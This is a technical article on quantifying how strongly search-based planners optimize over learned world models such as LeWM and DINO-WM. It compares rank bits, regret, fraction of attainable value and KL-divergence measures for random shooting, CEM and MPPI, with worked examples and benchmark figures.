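# Measuring how hard a planner optimizes over a learned world model

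## How a planner searches a learned world model

A world model is learned from data and predicts the state that will follow from an environment's current state and a proposed sequence of actions. A planner is a search procedure that runs many action sequences through the world model, scores each predicted outcome, and passes the best-scoring sequence to a robot or simulated agent to execute.

Researchers usually report whether such a planner succeeds at its task, but how hard it optimizes is a separate question. Candidate measures are how improbable its result would be if plans were picked at random (in bits), how far it falls short of a better planner (regret), and what share of the possible improvement it achieves (the fraction of attainable value). These measures can lead to very different conclusions, especially when the world model is wrong and a plan that scores well in the model turns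 out badly in the world.

Interest in measuring how hard a planner optimizes comes partly from a proposal for building intelligent machines in general. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent in which an actor module proposes action sequences, a world model predicts their consequences, and a cost module assigns each prediction a single number. At run time, the actor searches for the sequence with the lowest estimated cost, carries out the first action or few, and then searches again. Designers fix one part of the cost by hand, and a second part learns to predict the first part's future values.

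An old worry in AI safety applies to this design. Suppose the designers choose a cost function that leaves out something people care about. A weak search stays among ordinary plans, where low cost and good results mostly go together, but a strong search reaches rare plans that have low cost and bad results. The argument is that the harm from a wrong objective therefore grows with the strength of the optimization. The same reasoning applies when the cost function is correct but the world model is inaccurate, because the planner uses both to rank plans. Anyone who wants to cap or report the strength of the optimization needs a unit for it.

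### From camera images to a cost

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes LeWM, a small world model with about 15 million parameters. An encoder compresses a camera image into a list of 192 numbers, the latent state $z$. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Maes and colleagues train both on recorded episodes, without rewards or task labels. The training loss penalizes the gap between the predicted and actual next latent states, and a second term stops the encoder from mapping every image to the same point, which would make prediction trivial.

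The task arrives only at run time, as a picture of the goal. The encoder turns it into a goal latent $z_g$. To score a plan, the planner feeds its actions to the predictor one step after another (a rollout) and measures how far the final predicted state $\hat z_H$ lies from the goal:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

DINO-WM (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has the same parts, except that it uses DINOv2, unchanged, as its encoder. DINOv2 is an image network trained on a large, general collection of pictures, and it represents an image as 196 patches with 384 numbers each.

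In most experiments with these models, one predictor step covers five consecutive actions and a plan spans five steps, so a plan is 25 actions long. On a task with two numbers per action, the planner searches a 50-dimensional space.

### The benchmark tasks

A handful of simulated tasks recur in this literature.

- Push-T: a pusher shoves a T-shaped block across a flat surface into a goal pose. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, give the success rule: pusher and block must both end close to their goal positions, and the block within 20 degrees of its goal angle.
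- Wall: a dot moves from one room to another through a door in the dividing wall.
- Two-Room: the same kind of navigation, in a separate environment with its own training data.
- Cube: a robot arm picks up a cube and places it at a target location.
- AntMaze: a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, so it has to coordinate its joints as well as find the route.

The best possible result depends on how evaluators choose goals. On Two-Room and Cube, Maes and colleagues take a start state from a recorded episode and use the state 25 time steps later as the goal. The recorded actions reach that goal, so a planner's failure can't be explained by the goal being impossible.

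### One planning round

Random shooting is the simplest planner. It draws action sequences from a fixed distribution, such as a standard normal distribution for every coordinate of every action. It rolls each sequence out in the world model, computes its cost, and returns the one with the lowest cost.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) repeats this and moves the distribution as it goes. With the settings that Maes and colleagues use on Push-T, one round runs as follows:

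1. Draw 300 action sequences from the current distribution, which starts at mean zero and variance one.
2. Roll each out in the world model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest, the "elites".
4. Reset the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites.
5. Return to step 1, and stop after 30 iterations.

That makes 9,000 rollouts of five steps each, which *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) counts as 45,000 passes through the predictor. On their other tasks, Maes and colleagues stop after 10 iterations, or 3,000 rollouts. The search is not guaranteed to find the best available plan, and it gets harder as the number of action dimensions grows.

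Tian, Wen and Li (2026) note in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that the released planners for DINO-WM and LeWM return the mean of the final distribution. This mean averages good plans, but the planner may never have scored the mean itself. Measuring the selection behind it therefore requires scoring the mean separately.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples, but it discards nothing outright. It starts from a current plan $u$, adds random noise $\epsilon^{(k)}$ to make $K$ variants, and rolls each out to get a cost $J^{(k)}$. The new plan is a weighted average of the variants. *Sampling at Scale* (2026), a paper on trajectory planning for several agents at once, writes the update as

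$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-\alpha J^{(k)})}{\sum_r \exp(-\alpha J^{(r)})}, \qquad u_t \leftarrow u_t + \sum_k w_k\, \epsilon_t^{(k)}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the average favours low-cost plans. For three variants with costs 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha = 5$, the lowest-cost variant has a weight of 0.99 and the others have almost none. When $\alpha = 0$, the update is a plain average and doesn't favour low-cost plans.

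MPPI came out of robotics, where each search has to finish before the vehicle needs its next command. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car aggressively around a dirt track. They calculated that sampling 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, takes about 4.8 million queries to the dynamics model per second.

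Gradient descent uses no sampling. It starts with one action sequence, computes by backpropagation how the cost would change with each action, and adjusts every action to reduce the cost, $a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\, \partial C / \partial a_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This requires a differentiable world model, such as a neural network. Gradient descent has done poorly on these models, although in theory it should be more efficient than sampling. When Zhou and colleagues executed plans without any correction, gradient descent succeeded on 28% of Push-T problems and CEM on 86%. Nguyen and colleagues tested four LeWM tasks, where gradient descent succeeded 2.5% to 32% of the time and the best sampling planner on each task succeeded 70% to 88% of the time. They ran gradient descent for 30 iterations at a library's default settings, so poor tuning may explain some of the gap.

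### Replanning

Prediction errors add up over a rollout, so most systems execute only part of a plan before taking a new observation and planning again. This is called model predictive control (MPC). Williams and colleagues send only the first action to the motors, then shift the rest of the plan forward by one step as the starting point for the next search. Maes and colleagues execute all 25 actions before taking a new observation, so they plan twice in a 50-step episode.

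Replanning can correct many bad plans. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it raised CEM's success rate from 74% to 96% on Wall and from 80% to 98% on PointMaze, where a ball has to roll through a maze, but only from 86% to 90% on Push-T. Yin and colleagues found that, with the standard CEM planner on Wall and PointMaze, 179 of 600 episodes had not reached the goal after the first round, and 33 still had not after the third.

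An episode's success rate depends on several searches and the corrections between them, so a planner can look strong over an episode even if each search is mediocre. Researchers therefore need to specify whether a figure for how hard a planner optimizes describes a single planning round or a whole episode.

### Predicted value and realized value

A plan's predicted value is how good it is according to the world model, and its realized value is how good it is when executed. If the planner minimizes a cost, value is the negative of that cost. Tian and colleagues compute both costs for the same plan. The predicted cost is the planner's objective. To get the realized cost, they run the plan in the simulator and apply the same objective to the resulting image.

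Optimism is a plan's predicted value minus its realized value. Value here is negative cost, so a plan with a predicted cost of 0.1 and a realized cost of 1.5 has an optimism of 1.4. If plans were chosen without regard to their score, overestimates and underestimates could cancel on average. But a planner keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted costs, and a predicted cost can be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost. The planner selects for both, so a longer search can end in a worse plan.

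Planning can fail in two ways. In a search failure, the planner never finds a good plan. In a model failure, the model scores a bad plan higher than a good one. Both leave the block in the wrong place, so you can't tell them apart from the outcome alone.

Realized value can mean either realized latent cost or realized success, and the choice can change how a planner is judged. Latent cost uses the latent distance to the goal image as a proxy for the task, while the benchmark applies its own success rule. Among 34 failed Push-T episodes with JEPA-WMs, another family of latent world models, Yin and colleagues found 18 in which the block had reached its goal pose and only the pusher was out of position. A person might call these near misses, but the benchmark counts them as failures.

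### Effort, improbability and closeness to the best

"This planner optimizes hard" can mean that it spends a lot of effort, that its result would be very unlikely by chance, or that its result is close to the best possible.

Effort is the easiest measure to count and the least informative. It can be measured in rollouts, predictor passes or seconds, which need not increase together. Zhou and colleagues report that a CEM search with DINO-WM took 53 seconds for only 1,000 rollouts, while Maes and colleagues report that planning with LeWM is up to 48 times faster. Effort is also an input to the search, and gradient descent can run all its iterations and still return a poor plan.

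A plan or outcome is improbable only relative to a base distribution, which is the distribution over plans or outcomes that represents "no optimization". Williams and colleagues use the term for a distribution over control sequences, usually the one that results when the controller commands nothing and only noise moves the vehicle, and they compare its role to that of a Bayesian prior. For CEM, the obvious candidate is the distribution it starts from.

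The standard CEM planner for DINO-WM draws the five actions of a block independently, so they largely cancel out. Yin and colleagues calculate that, under this sampling distribution, a block's average action in one coordinate has only about a 4.7% chance of reaching the size typical of the Push-T training data. If the planner instead draws one action per block and holds it for all five steps, the chance is 37%. An ordinary sustained push therefore counts as 4.4 bits of selection relative to the first sampling distribution, but only 1.4 bits relative to the second.

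Measuring how close a planner comes to the best also requires a reference. This can be an oracle planner, which has a better search than the deployed planner, access to the true dynamics, or both. In a simulated benchmark, the simulator can supply the true dynamics. An oracle with only a better search has the same model errors as the deployed planner, so it sets a different standard from an oracle that uses the true dynamics.

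Bits of selection are the number of times one must halve the base distribution to reach the share of plans that do at least as well as the chosen one. Regret is the oracle planner's realized value minus the deployed planner's. The fraction of attainable value is the deployed planner's gain over the base average, divided by the oracle's gain over that average.

A toy problem illustrates all three measures. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, equally likely under the base distribution, with values from 1 to 1,000 and an average of 500.5. The planner picks the tenth best plan, worth 991, and the oracle picks the best, worth 1,000. Ten of the 1,000 plans do at least as well as the planner's choice, which gives −log₂(10/1,000) = 6.64 bits. Regret is 1,000 − 991 = 9. The fraction of attainable value is (991 − 500.5) / (1,000 − 500.5), or 0.98.

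| Case | Bits | Regret | Fraction of attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values 1 to 1,000, model correct | 6.64 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Same, but the best plan is worth 2,000 | 6.64 | 1,009 | 0.33 |
| Values 1 to 1,000, model wrong, chosen plan really worth 400 | 6.64 predicted, 0.73 realized | 600 | −0.20 |

None of the three numbers measures how much work the planner did. A planner that scored 100 of the plans, picked at random, and kept the best would on average choose about the tenth-best plan overall. A planner that scored all 1,000 and chose the tenth best would do ten times the work and end up in the same row of the table.

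The second case changes the value of only one plan, which the planner did not choose. The number of bits stays the same because it depends only on rank. Regret rises sharply and the fraction falls sharply because the planner has now missed a lot of value. Regret also depends on the units, so multiplying every value by ten multiplies regret by ten but leaves the bits and the fraction unchanged.

In the third case, the world model is faulty. The chosen plan is still tenth best by predicted value, but its realized value is 400, while the realized values of all the plans still run from 1 to 1,000. The selection is still 6.64 bits when counted with predicted values (model bits), but it is 0.73 bits when counted with realized values (real bits), because 601 of the 1,000 plans have a realized value of at least 400. The fraction is negative because a plan drawn at random would have done better on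 average.

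## Bits by rank: the best of N random plans

Counting optimization in bits goes back to *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post about how small a target an optimizer hits. The measure takes an ordering of outcomes from worst to best and a way of weighing sets of outcomes, which for a finite set can be a plain count. The score is minus the base-two logarithm of the share of total weight on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The 6.64 bits in the toy problem are an example of this score.

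A later post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), takes the weights from a default distribution, meaning the observer's beliefs about what would happen if the optimizer did not act. With base distribution $p$ and value $V$, the rank bits of an outcome $x$ are

$$B(x) = -\log_2 \Pr_{x' \sim p}\left[V(x') \ge V(x)\right]$$

Yudkowsky also describes how to score a plan instead of an outcome. If you know what each plan leads to, you can measure how improbably good the chosen plan is among all possible plans. Planners need this version because they sample plans, not outcomes.

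### The expected score of random shooting

Random shooting draws $N$ plans independently from the base and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. For any plan, let $u$ be the share of the base with a predicted value at least as high. If no two plans tie, a plan drawn from the base is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1, since 1% of plans are in the top 1%, 2% in the top 2%, and so on. The planner keeps the plan with the smallest $u$, and that plan's rank bits are $-\log_2 u$.

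The average is easiest to find with natural logarithms. The quantity $t = -\ln u$ exceeds any number $s$ with probability $e^{-s}$, so it behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts one unit of time on average and doesn't age. The best of $N$ plans corresponds to the last of $N$ bulbs to burn out. While $k$ bulbs are still burning, the next failure comes after $1/k$ units on average. Adding up the waits gives the harmonic number $H_N$, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits:

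$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bits}] = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N\right) = \frac{H_N}{\ln 2} \approx \log_2 N + 0.83$$

The approximation holds for large $N$.

| Plans drawn | Expected rank bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 64 | 6.84 |
| 300 | 9.06 |
| 9,000 | 13.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 |

Each doubling of the number of plans adds about one bit. Random shooting with 9,000 rollouts, the budget of the CEM search on Push-T, tries thirty times as many plans as a 300-plan search and yields 4.9 more bits on average. Single searches vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 1.85 bits when $N$ is large, so an evaluator needs about a hundred searches to estimate the average to within 0.2 bits.

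The single random draw in the first row involves no selection but scores 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits, on average, so 1.44 bits is the reading for "no optimization". Only the worst outcome in the base scores zero. A random draw lands in the top half of the base half the time, which is worth at least 1 bit, and in the top quarter a quarter of the time, which is worth at least 2. Ties lower the average, because every plan tied with the chosen one counts as doing at least as well. Divergence bits, which compare whole distributions of plans, do give zero for a single draw.

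### Model bits and real bits

The formula contains $N$ and nothing about the task or the world model. If a model's scores were pure noise, random shooting with 300 plans would still average 9.06 bits by those scores. A planner that searches a learned model therefore needs two figures. With $\hat V$ for predicted value, $V$ for realized value and $a^*$ for the chosen plan, they are

$$\text{model bits} = -\log_2 \Pr_{a \sim p}\left[\hat V(a) \ge \hat V(a^*)\right], \qquad \text{real bits} = -\log_2 \Pr_{a \sim p}\left[V(a) \ge V(a^*)\right]$$

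Both use the same chosen plan and the same base, and differ only in the scoring. *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for a robot-arm planner, in which candidate plans are executed in full to see where they really end.

If the model's ranking is noise, the chosen plan is in effect a random draw and averages 1.44 real bits. If the ranking is exactly backwards, the planner picks the worst of its $N$ plans, which for 300 plans averages 0.005 real bits. So if the average is below 1.44, picking a plan at random would do better, at least by rank.

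*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on the task of steering a small disc to a coloured zone in a scene with at most two other objects. One was a standard LeWM, and the other had an extra training loss that forced its latent states to keep information about the actions. In each of 30 scenes, Strohm and colleagues drew 64 plans from CEM's starting distribution, scored them with the model, and executed all of them in the simulator. The best of 64 plans averages 6.84 model bits under either model, but the rank correlation between predicted and realized cost was −0.02 for the standard model and 0.84 for the one with the extra loss. With a correlation near zero, the standard model's top-ranked plan probably averages little more than the 1.44 real bits of a random draw. In full planning runs on this task,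 the standard model succeeded 0.7% of the time, against 99% for the model with the extra loss.

In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran a similar test on released models, with 64 plans in each of 144 episodes. On PointMaze, 9.7% of the plans from the search's first round, before any selection, reached the goal, so a success counts as −log₂(0.097) = 3.4 real bits and a failure as 0. The plan with the best JEPA-WM score succeeded in 44% of episodes, for an average of 1.5 real bits, compared with 0.3 for a random pick. Choosing perfectly among the same 64 plans would average 2.7, because 80% of episodes had at least one successful plan. No search, however long, can exceed 3.4 real bits here if the only outcomes are success and failure.

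A model can also rank plans worse than chance. Zhang and Li had JEPA-WM score recorded action sequences on a MetaWorld task in which a robot arm has to move its gripper past a wall. The sequence it scored best fell short of the best available one by about twice as much as a randomly chosen sequence did.

Measuring model bits takes only more rollouts in the model. Measuring real bits requires executing many plans from exactly the same starting state, which is possible in a simulator but usually not on a physical robot. How many model bits carry over into real bits depends on the size and shape of the model's errors, so it can't be calculated from $N$ alone.

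### The choice of base distribution

Zhang and Li also executed plans from two sources that don't depend on the planner: actions recorded in the training data from nearby starting states, and hand-built sequences such as constant pushes and sine waves. The success counts for each source, pooled over all episodes, show how many bits a success represents relative to that source.

| Task | CEM's starting distribution | Recorded actions | Hand-built sequences |
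|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Push-T | 9.8 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| Wall | 12.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

The choice of reference distribution hardly matters on PointMaze. On Wall, successful plans are about 20 times rarer under CEM's starting distribution than under recorded behaviour, so the same success counts as 4.4 bits more. The two 12.2-bit entries are each estimated from only two successes among 9,216 plans, so they could easily be off by a bit or more.

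Much of this comes from how the planner represents a plan. Independent random actions mostly cancel out, as Yin and colleagues' Push-T figures showed, while holding an action for several steps moves the agent farther. In Strohm and colleagues' pushing scenes, random actions never succeeded at any difficulty level. Moving in one fixed direction for a fixed time, regardless of the goal, solved 20% of the medium scenes with the best direction and duration chosen in hindsight. Some successes that are extremely rare under a base of random jitter would therefore be fairly ordinary under a base of random straight pushes.

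Designers often build such knowledge into the sampler. The random-shooting planner in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) draws sequences made of constant blocks and always adds three fixed sequences: full negative action, no action, and full positive action. The harmonic formula doesn't quite fit this planner because those three are not drawn at random. If one of them is excellent, the planner scores many bits without searching for it.

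Yudkowsky notes that an obvious solution doesn't feel improbable to a person, because the intuitive baseline they judge it against already contains a good deal of intelligence. A random noise generator could be very unlikely to produce the same solution. Two figures in bits are comparable only if they use the same sampling distribution, so a published figure needs to be reported with its distribution.

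### Order without size

As the toy problem showed, rank bits depend only on the order of outcomes. Reaching the second best of three equally likely outcomes scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits, whether the three are worth 0, 99 and 100 or 0, 1 and 100. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a defect and tries a version weighted by utility, but adding a terrible outcome with zero probability changes the weighted score.

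Armstrong (2012) raises the same complaint in *How to measure optimisation power*, with dangerous AI in mind. Bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. Armstrong writes that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is "not one to fear". One commenter replied that this is due to the problem, not the AI. If values run from 0 to 1 and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99, one bit of selection secures 0.99 and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

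The commenter is right if the scoring function is correct, but with a learned model those hundred bits may do harm. When plans are almost tied in predicted value, small model errors determine which one ranks first. Zhang and Li show a PointMaze search in which the top plan, with a predicted latent distance of 0.614, missed the goal, while a plan at 0.627 reached it.

Armstrong also asks what "a million random tries" means, which is the problem of the base again, and briefly suggests an alternative. Researchers had proposed "reduced impact" metrics, meant to keep an AI's effect on the world small. These could be used in reverse, with a large deviation from the status quo counted as strong optimization. For a planner, the deviation might be the distance between the final state and the state if the robot had stayed still. This avoids a distribution over plans, but it counts any large disturbance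 as strong optimization. An arm that sweeps everything off the table would score much higher than one that moves a block one centimetre into exactly the right position.

### Easy actions and predictable planners

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects with an example of two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores far more bits. The objection is strongest when the base distribution is over worlds. If it is over plans, and the two buttons are the only plans, choosing the better button scores 1 bit however rare the resulting world is.

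Part of the objection remains, because a rare plan can still be easy to find. A commenter on Armstrong's post compares subtraction with finding an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula. Subtraction is trivial, but nobody knows a fast general method for the logic problem. If you set up both problems so that a random guess has the same chance of being right, a correct answer to either scores the same number of bits. Similarly, if predicted cost is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the plan, gradient descent can reach an extremely rare plan in a few steps.

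Another participant in that discussion objected that exhaustive search would get the maximum score. The reply was that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and that a search that runs out of time achieves nothing. For planners, this means a figure in bits describes a search procedure at a stated budget, not the algorithm alone.

A deeper objection, raised in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer!" Someone with the planner's code, world model and random seed can compute its plan in advance. If the base were that person's beliefs, the plan would have probability one and score zero bits.

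The reply in the same discussion is that the base is supposed to exclude the optimizer. Suppose that without a tidying robot, a room would be tidy with probability 1/2,048. A robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't change the score, because the probability describes the room without the robot. You could even run the experiment with and without the robot.

That works for a robot in a room. In general, though, you have to forget the optimizer while keeping your other beliefs about the world fixed, which requires already knowing where the optimizer begins and ends. A method for building the base would then need to detect optimizers in it, so it couldn't be used to find them in the first place.

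Random shooting mostly avoids this problem because its code specifies the sampling distribution, so "no optimization" can mean one draw from it. The problem returns with methods like the "policy shooting" in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which samples plans around the actions that a trained policy suggests. Because training has already led the policy to favor some actions over others, even one draw from that sampler reflects optimization.

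### Estimating large values

Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact values for most real problems. The direct method is to draw plans from the base and count how many do at least as well as the chosen one. About one draw in 16,000 does at 14 bits, and about one in 1.1 × 10¹² does at 40 bits. Williams and colleagues' racing controller sampled 48,000 trajectories a second, and at that rate finding one such plan at 40 bits would take about 265 days on average.

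Random shooting can't reach 40 bits in practice, because it would have to sample about 2⁴⁰ plans, or roughly a trillion. CEM and gradient descent can, because they move towards good plans step by step instead of drawing every plan independently from the base distribution. For example, if a plan consists of 50 numbers and the base distribution draws each one independently and symmetrically about zero, the probability of getting every sign right is 2⁻⁵⁰, which is 50 bits.

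Engineers face the same difficulty when they estimate the probability of rare failures. One of their tools is multilevel splitting, which *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) describes as fixing a series of increasing thresholds and estimating the chance of passing each one given the last. For thresholds $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_m$, where $v_m$ is the value of the chosen plan,

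$$\Pr[V \ge v_m] = \Pr[V \ge v_1] \prod_{k=2}^{m} \Pr[V \ge v_k \mid V \ge v_{k-1}]$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each threshold contributes its own bits. If one plan in ten passes each threshold, a threshold is worth 3.32 bits, and twelve of them make 40. A version for planners could run as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 plans from the base and score them.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the 100th best plan, and discard everything below it.
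3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy at random, many times over, and undo any change that takes it below the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new plans until the threshold reaches the chosen plan's value.

CEM also keeps the best plans and generates more like them. Unlike CEM's updates, the changes in step 3 must preserve the base distribution above the threshold. For a standard normal base, one such change replaces a plan $a$ with $\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,a + \beta\xi$, where $\xi$ is fresh normal noise and $\beta$ sets the size of the step. This is a form of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) mentions as a way to approximate the draws that the theory assumes are exact.

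Another variant replaces only the worst plan at each step. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) explains that with $n$ plans, each replacement multiplies the estimated probability by $1 - 1/n$. With 1,000 plans, reaching 40 bits takes about 27,700 replacements. If the draws are exact, the random error is about a quarter of a bit and the probability estimate is unbiased. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved the unbiasedness in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014).

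Draws are not exact in practice, and the errors can be large when there are several separate ways to succeed. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that the samples can get trapped in one region and give a wrong probability. Suppose plans can go around an obstacle on either side. At an early threshold, 99% of the plans that pass go left, but half of the plans that match the chosen plan's value go right. If all the surviving samples go left from that threshold on, the method misses the good plans that go right and reports about one bit too many.

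For model bits, it is practical to make tens of thousands of replacements, each with several trial changes. For real bits, every trial change requires another execution from the same starting state. The method also needs a graded score, because success and failure alone provide no intermediate thresholds. Zhang and Li's cost, the distance from the goal divided by the distance that counts as success, would work. A distance in a learned embedding is riskier. *SCARCE* (2026) uses such distances to set its thresholds for estimating rare failures, and when the failure probability is small, most of its error comes from harmless cases that score as close to failing.

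## Divergence from the sampling distribution: MPPI and the cross-entropy method

Rank bits score the one plan that a planner chose. Divergence bits compare two distributions. One is the base distribution $P$. The other, $Q$, is the distribution of plans the planner would choose if it repeated the search many times from the same starting state with new random seeds. With densities $p$ and $q$, and $V$ for a plan, the figure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in bits:

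$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{V \sim Q}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(V)}{p(V)}\right]$$

The ratio $q/p$ is how many times more likely a plan is under the planner than under the base. Suppose the base has eight equally likely plans, and the planner picks each of the best two half the time. Both plans become four times more likely, so the divergence is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A planner that takes a single random draw from the base has a divergence of 0.

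A planner that always picked one of the two worst plans would also score 2 bits. Value doesn't appear in the formula, so the metric doesn't have separate versions for modeled and real value. It measures how selective a planner is among plans, whether or not its world model is right.

### The best of N plans

For random shooting, the divergence has a simple formula. Let $u$ again be the share of the base with a predicted value at least as high as the chosen plan's. For a random draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws, its density is $N(1-u)^{N-1}$, and this is also the ratio $q/p$. Its average natural logarithm is $\ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln(1-u)]$. The quantity $-\ln(1-u)$ behaves like the time until the first of $N$ light bulbs fails, which averages $1/N$. So

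$$D = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N} \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the natural-logarithm unit, worth 1.44 bits.

| Plans drawn | Divergence bits | Expected rank bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 64 | 4.58 | 6.84 |
| 300 | 6.79 | 9.06 |
| 9,000 | 11.69 | 13.97 |

The gap settles at about 2.28 bits. Of this, 1.44 bits is the rank-bit score of a random draw. The other 0.83 arises because the best of $N$ draws lands near the very top of its usual range more often than it would if it were spread evenly over a top slice of the base. This raises rank bits more than it raises divergence.

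Language-model researchers use the same formula, with sampled answers in place of plans, and for years many of them treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Always returning the better one is the most extreme selection possible, and its divergence from the model is 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as $N$ rises. The bound is close when every output is so improbable that the $N$ samples rarely include a repeat. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score.

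Planners over continuous actions usually meet that condition, but planners over discrete actions may not. For example, with four possible moves and five steps there are 1,024 plans. If the base makes them equally likely, no planner can exceed 10 bits, but the formula would give 11.7 at $N = 9{,}000$.

As with model bits, a useless world model doesn't lower the figure, provided that it always gives the same plan the same score.

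### How MPPI trades cost against divergence

In MPPI, divergence is part of the objective. Williams and colleagues look for the distribution over plans that minimizes

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q[S(V)] + \lambda\, D(Q \,\|\, P)$$

where $S(V)$ is the predicted cost of plan $V$, $D$ is in nats, and the temperature $\lambda$ is the price, in units of cost, of one nat of divergence. Without the second term, the best distribution would put everything on the cheapest plan.

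Williams and colleagues solve this by finding a lower bound on $J$ and then a distribution that reaches it. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives a shorter proof. First, write both terms as one expectation:

$$J(Q) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln \frac{q(V)}{p(V)\,e^{-S(V)/\lambda}}\right]$$

The denominator isn't a probability density, because it doesn't integrate to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \mathbb{E}_P[e^{-S(V)/\lambda}]$, makes it one:

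$$q^*(V) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(V)\, e^{-S(V)/\lambda}$$

Substituting this back gives $J(Q) = \lambda D(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \lambda \ln Z$. The last term does not depend on $Q$, and the divergence is zero when $Q = Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so $Q^*$ minimizes $J$. If two plans are equally likely under the base distribution and their costs differ by $\lambda$, the higher-cost plan is $e \approx 2.7$ times less likely under $Q^*$.

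MPPI can't draw plans from $Q^*$ directly, so it fits a Gaussian of fixed spread to $Q^*$. The best fit is centred on the average plan under $Q^*$, and the weighted average in the MPPI update estimates this centre. Lee warns that the average can be a bad plan when $Q^*$ has separate clusters. If half of its plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may run into it.

### Estimating the divergence from the weights

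The same weights provide an estimate of the divergence at no extra cost. Suppose the planner draws $K$ plans from the base and gives plan $k$ the normalized weight $w_k$, proportional to $e^{-S_k/\lambda}$. The average of $e^{-S_k/\lambda}$ over the samples estimates $Z$, so the ratio $q^*/p$ at plan $k$ is approximately $K w_k$. Averaging its logarithm with the same weights gives

$$D(Q^* \,\|\, P) \approx \sum_k w_k \ln(K w_k) = \ln K - H(w), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_k w_k \ln w_k$$

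$H(w)$ is the entropy of the weights. It equals $\ln K$ when all weights are equal and zero when one plan has all the weight, so the estimate runs from 0 to $\ln K$.

For the three plans with costs 1, 2 and 3 from the introduction to MPPI, the estimate is 0 bits at $\alpha = 0$, 0.38 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.53 at $\alpha = 5$, where $\alpha$ is $1/\lambda$. The last value is just under the cap of $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. With the racing controller's 1,200 trajectories, the cap is 10.2 bits. An estimate close to the cap suggests that there are too few samples, since the true divergence could be far higher.

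The estimate also needs care after the first update, because MPPI then samples around its current plan instead of from the base. In that case $\ln K - H(w)$ measures how far the target lies from the current sampling distribution, which can be a small step even if the plan is already far from the base. To recover the divergence from the base, an evaluator can use the costs directly:

$$D(Q^* \,\|\, P) \approx -\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_k w_k S_k - \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k\right), \qquad r_k = e^{-S_k/\lambda}\,\frac{p(V_k)}{q_U(V_k)}$$

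Here $q_U$ is the density the planner sampled from, and the weights are the $r_k$ divided by their sum. The density ratio corrects for sampling from $q_U$ instead of the intended distribution. Lee notes that it is easy to leave out of informal implementations of MPPI.

### Temperature as a dial

Lowering the temperature never reduces the divergence of $Q^*$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest-cost plan, and as $\lambda$ grows, $Q^*$ approaches the base. Lee works out a case with an exact answer, in which the plan is a single number, the base is a normal distribution centered at zero, and the cost is quadratic. With a base variance of one and a cost of $\tfrac12(v-2)^2$, the formulas give the following.

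| Temperature | Average action | Expected cost | Divergence bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (no selection) | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.062 | 3.46 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.0051 | 5.44 |
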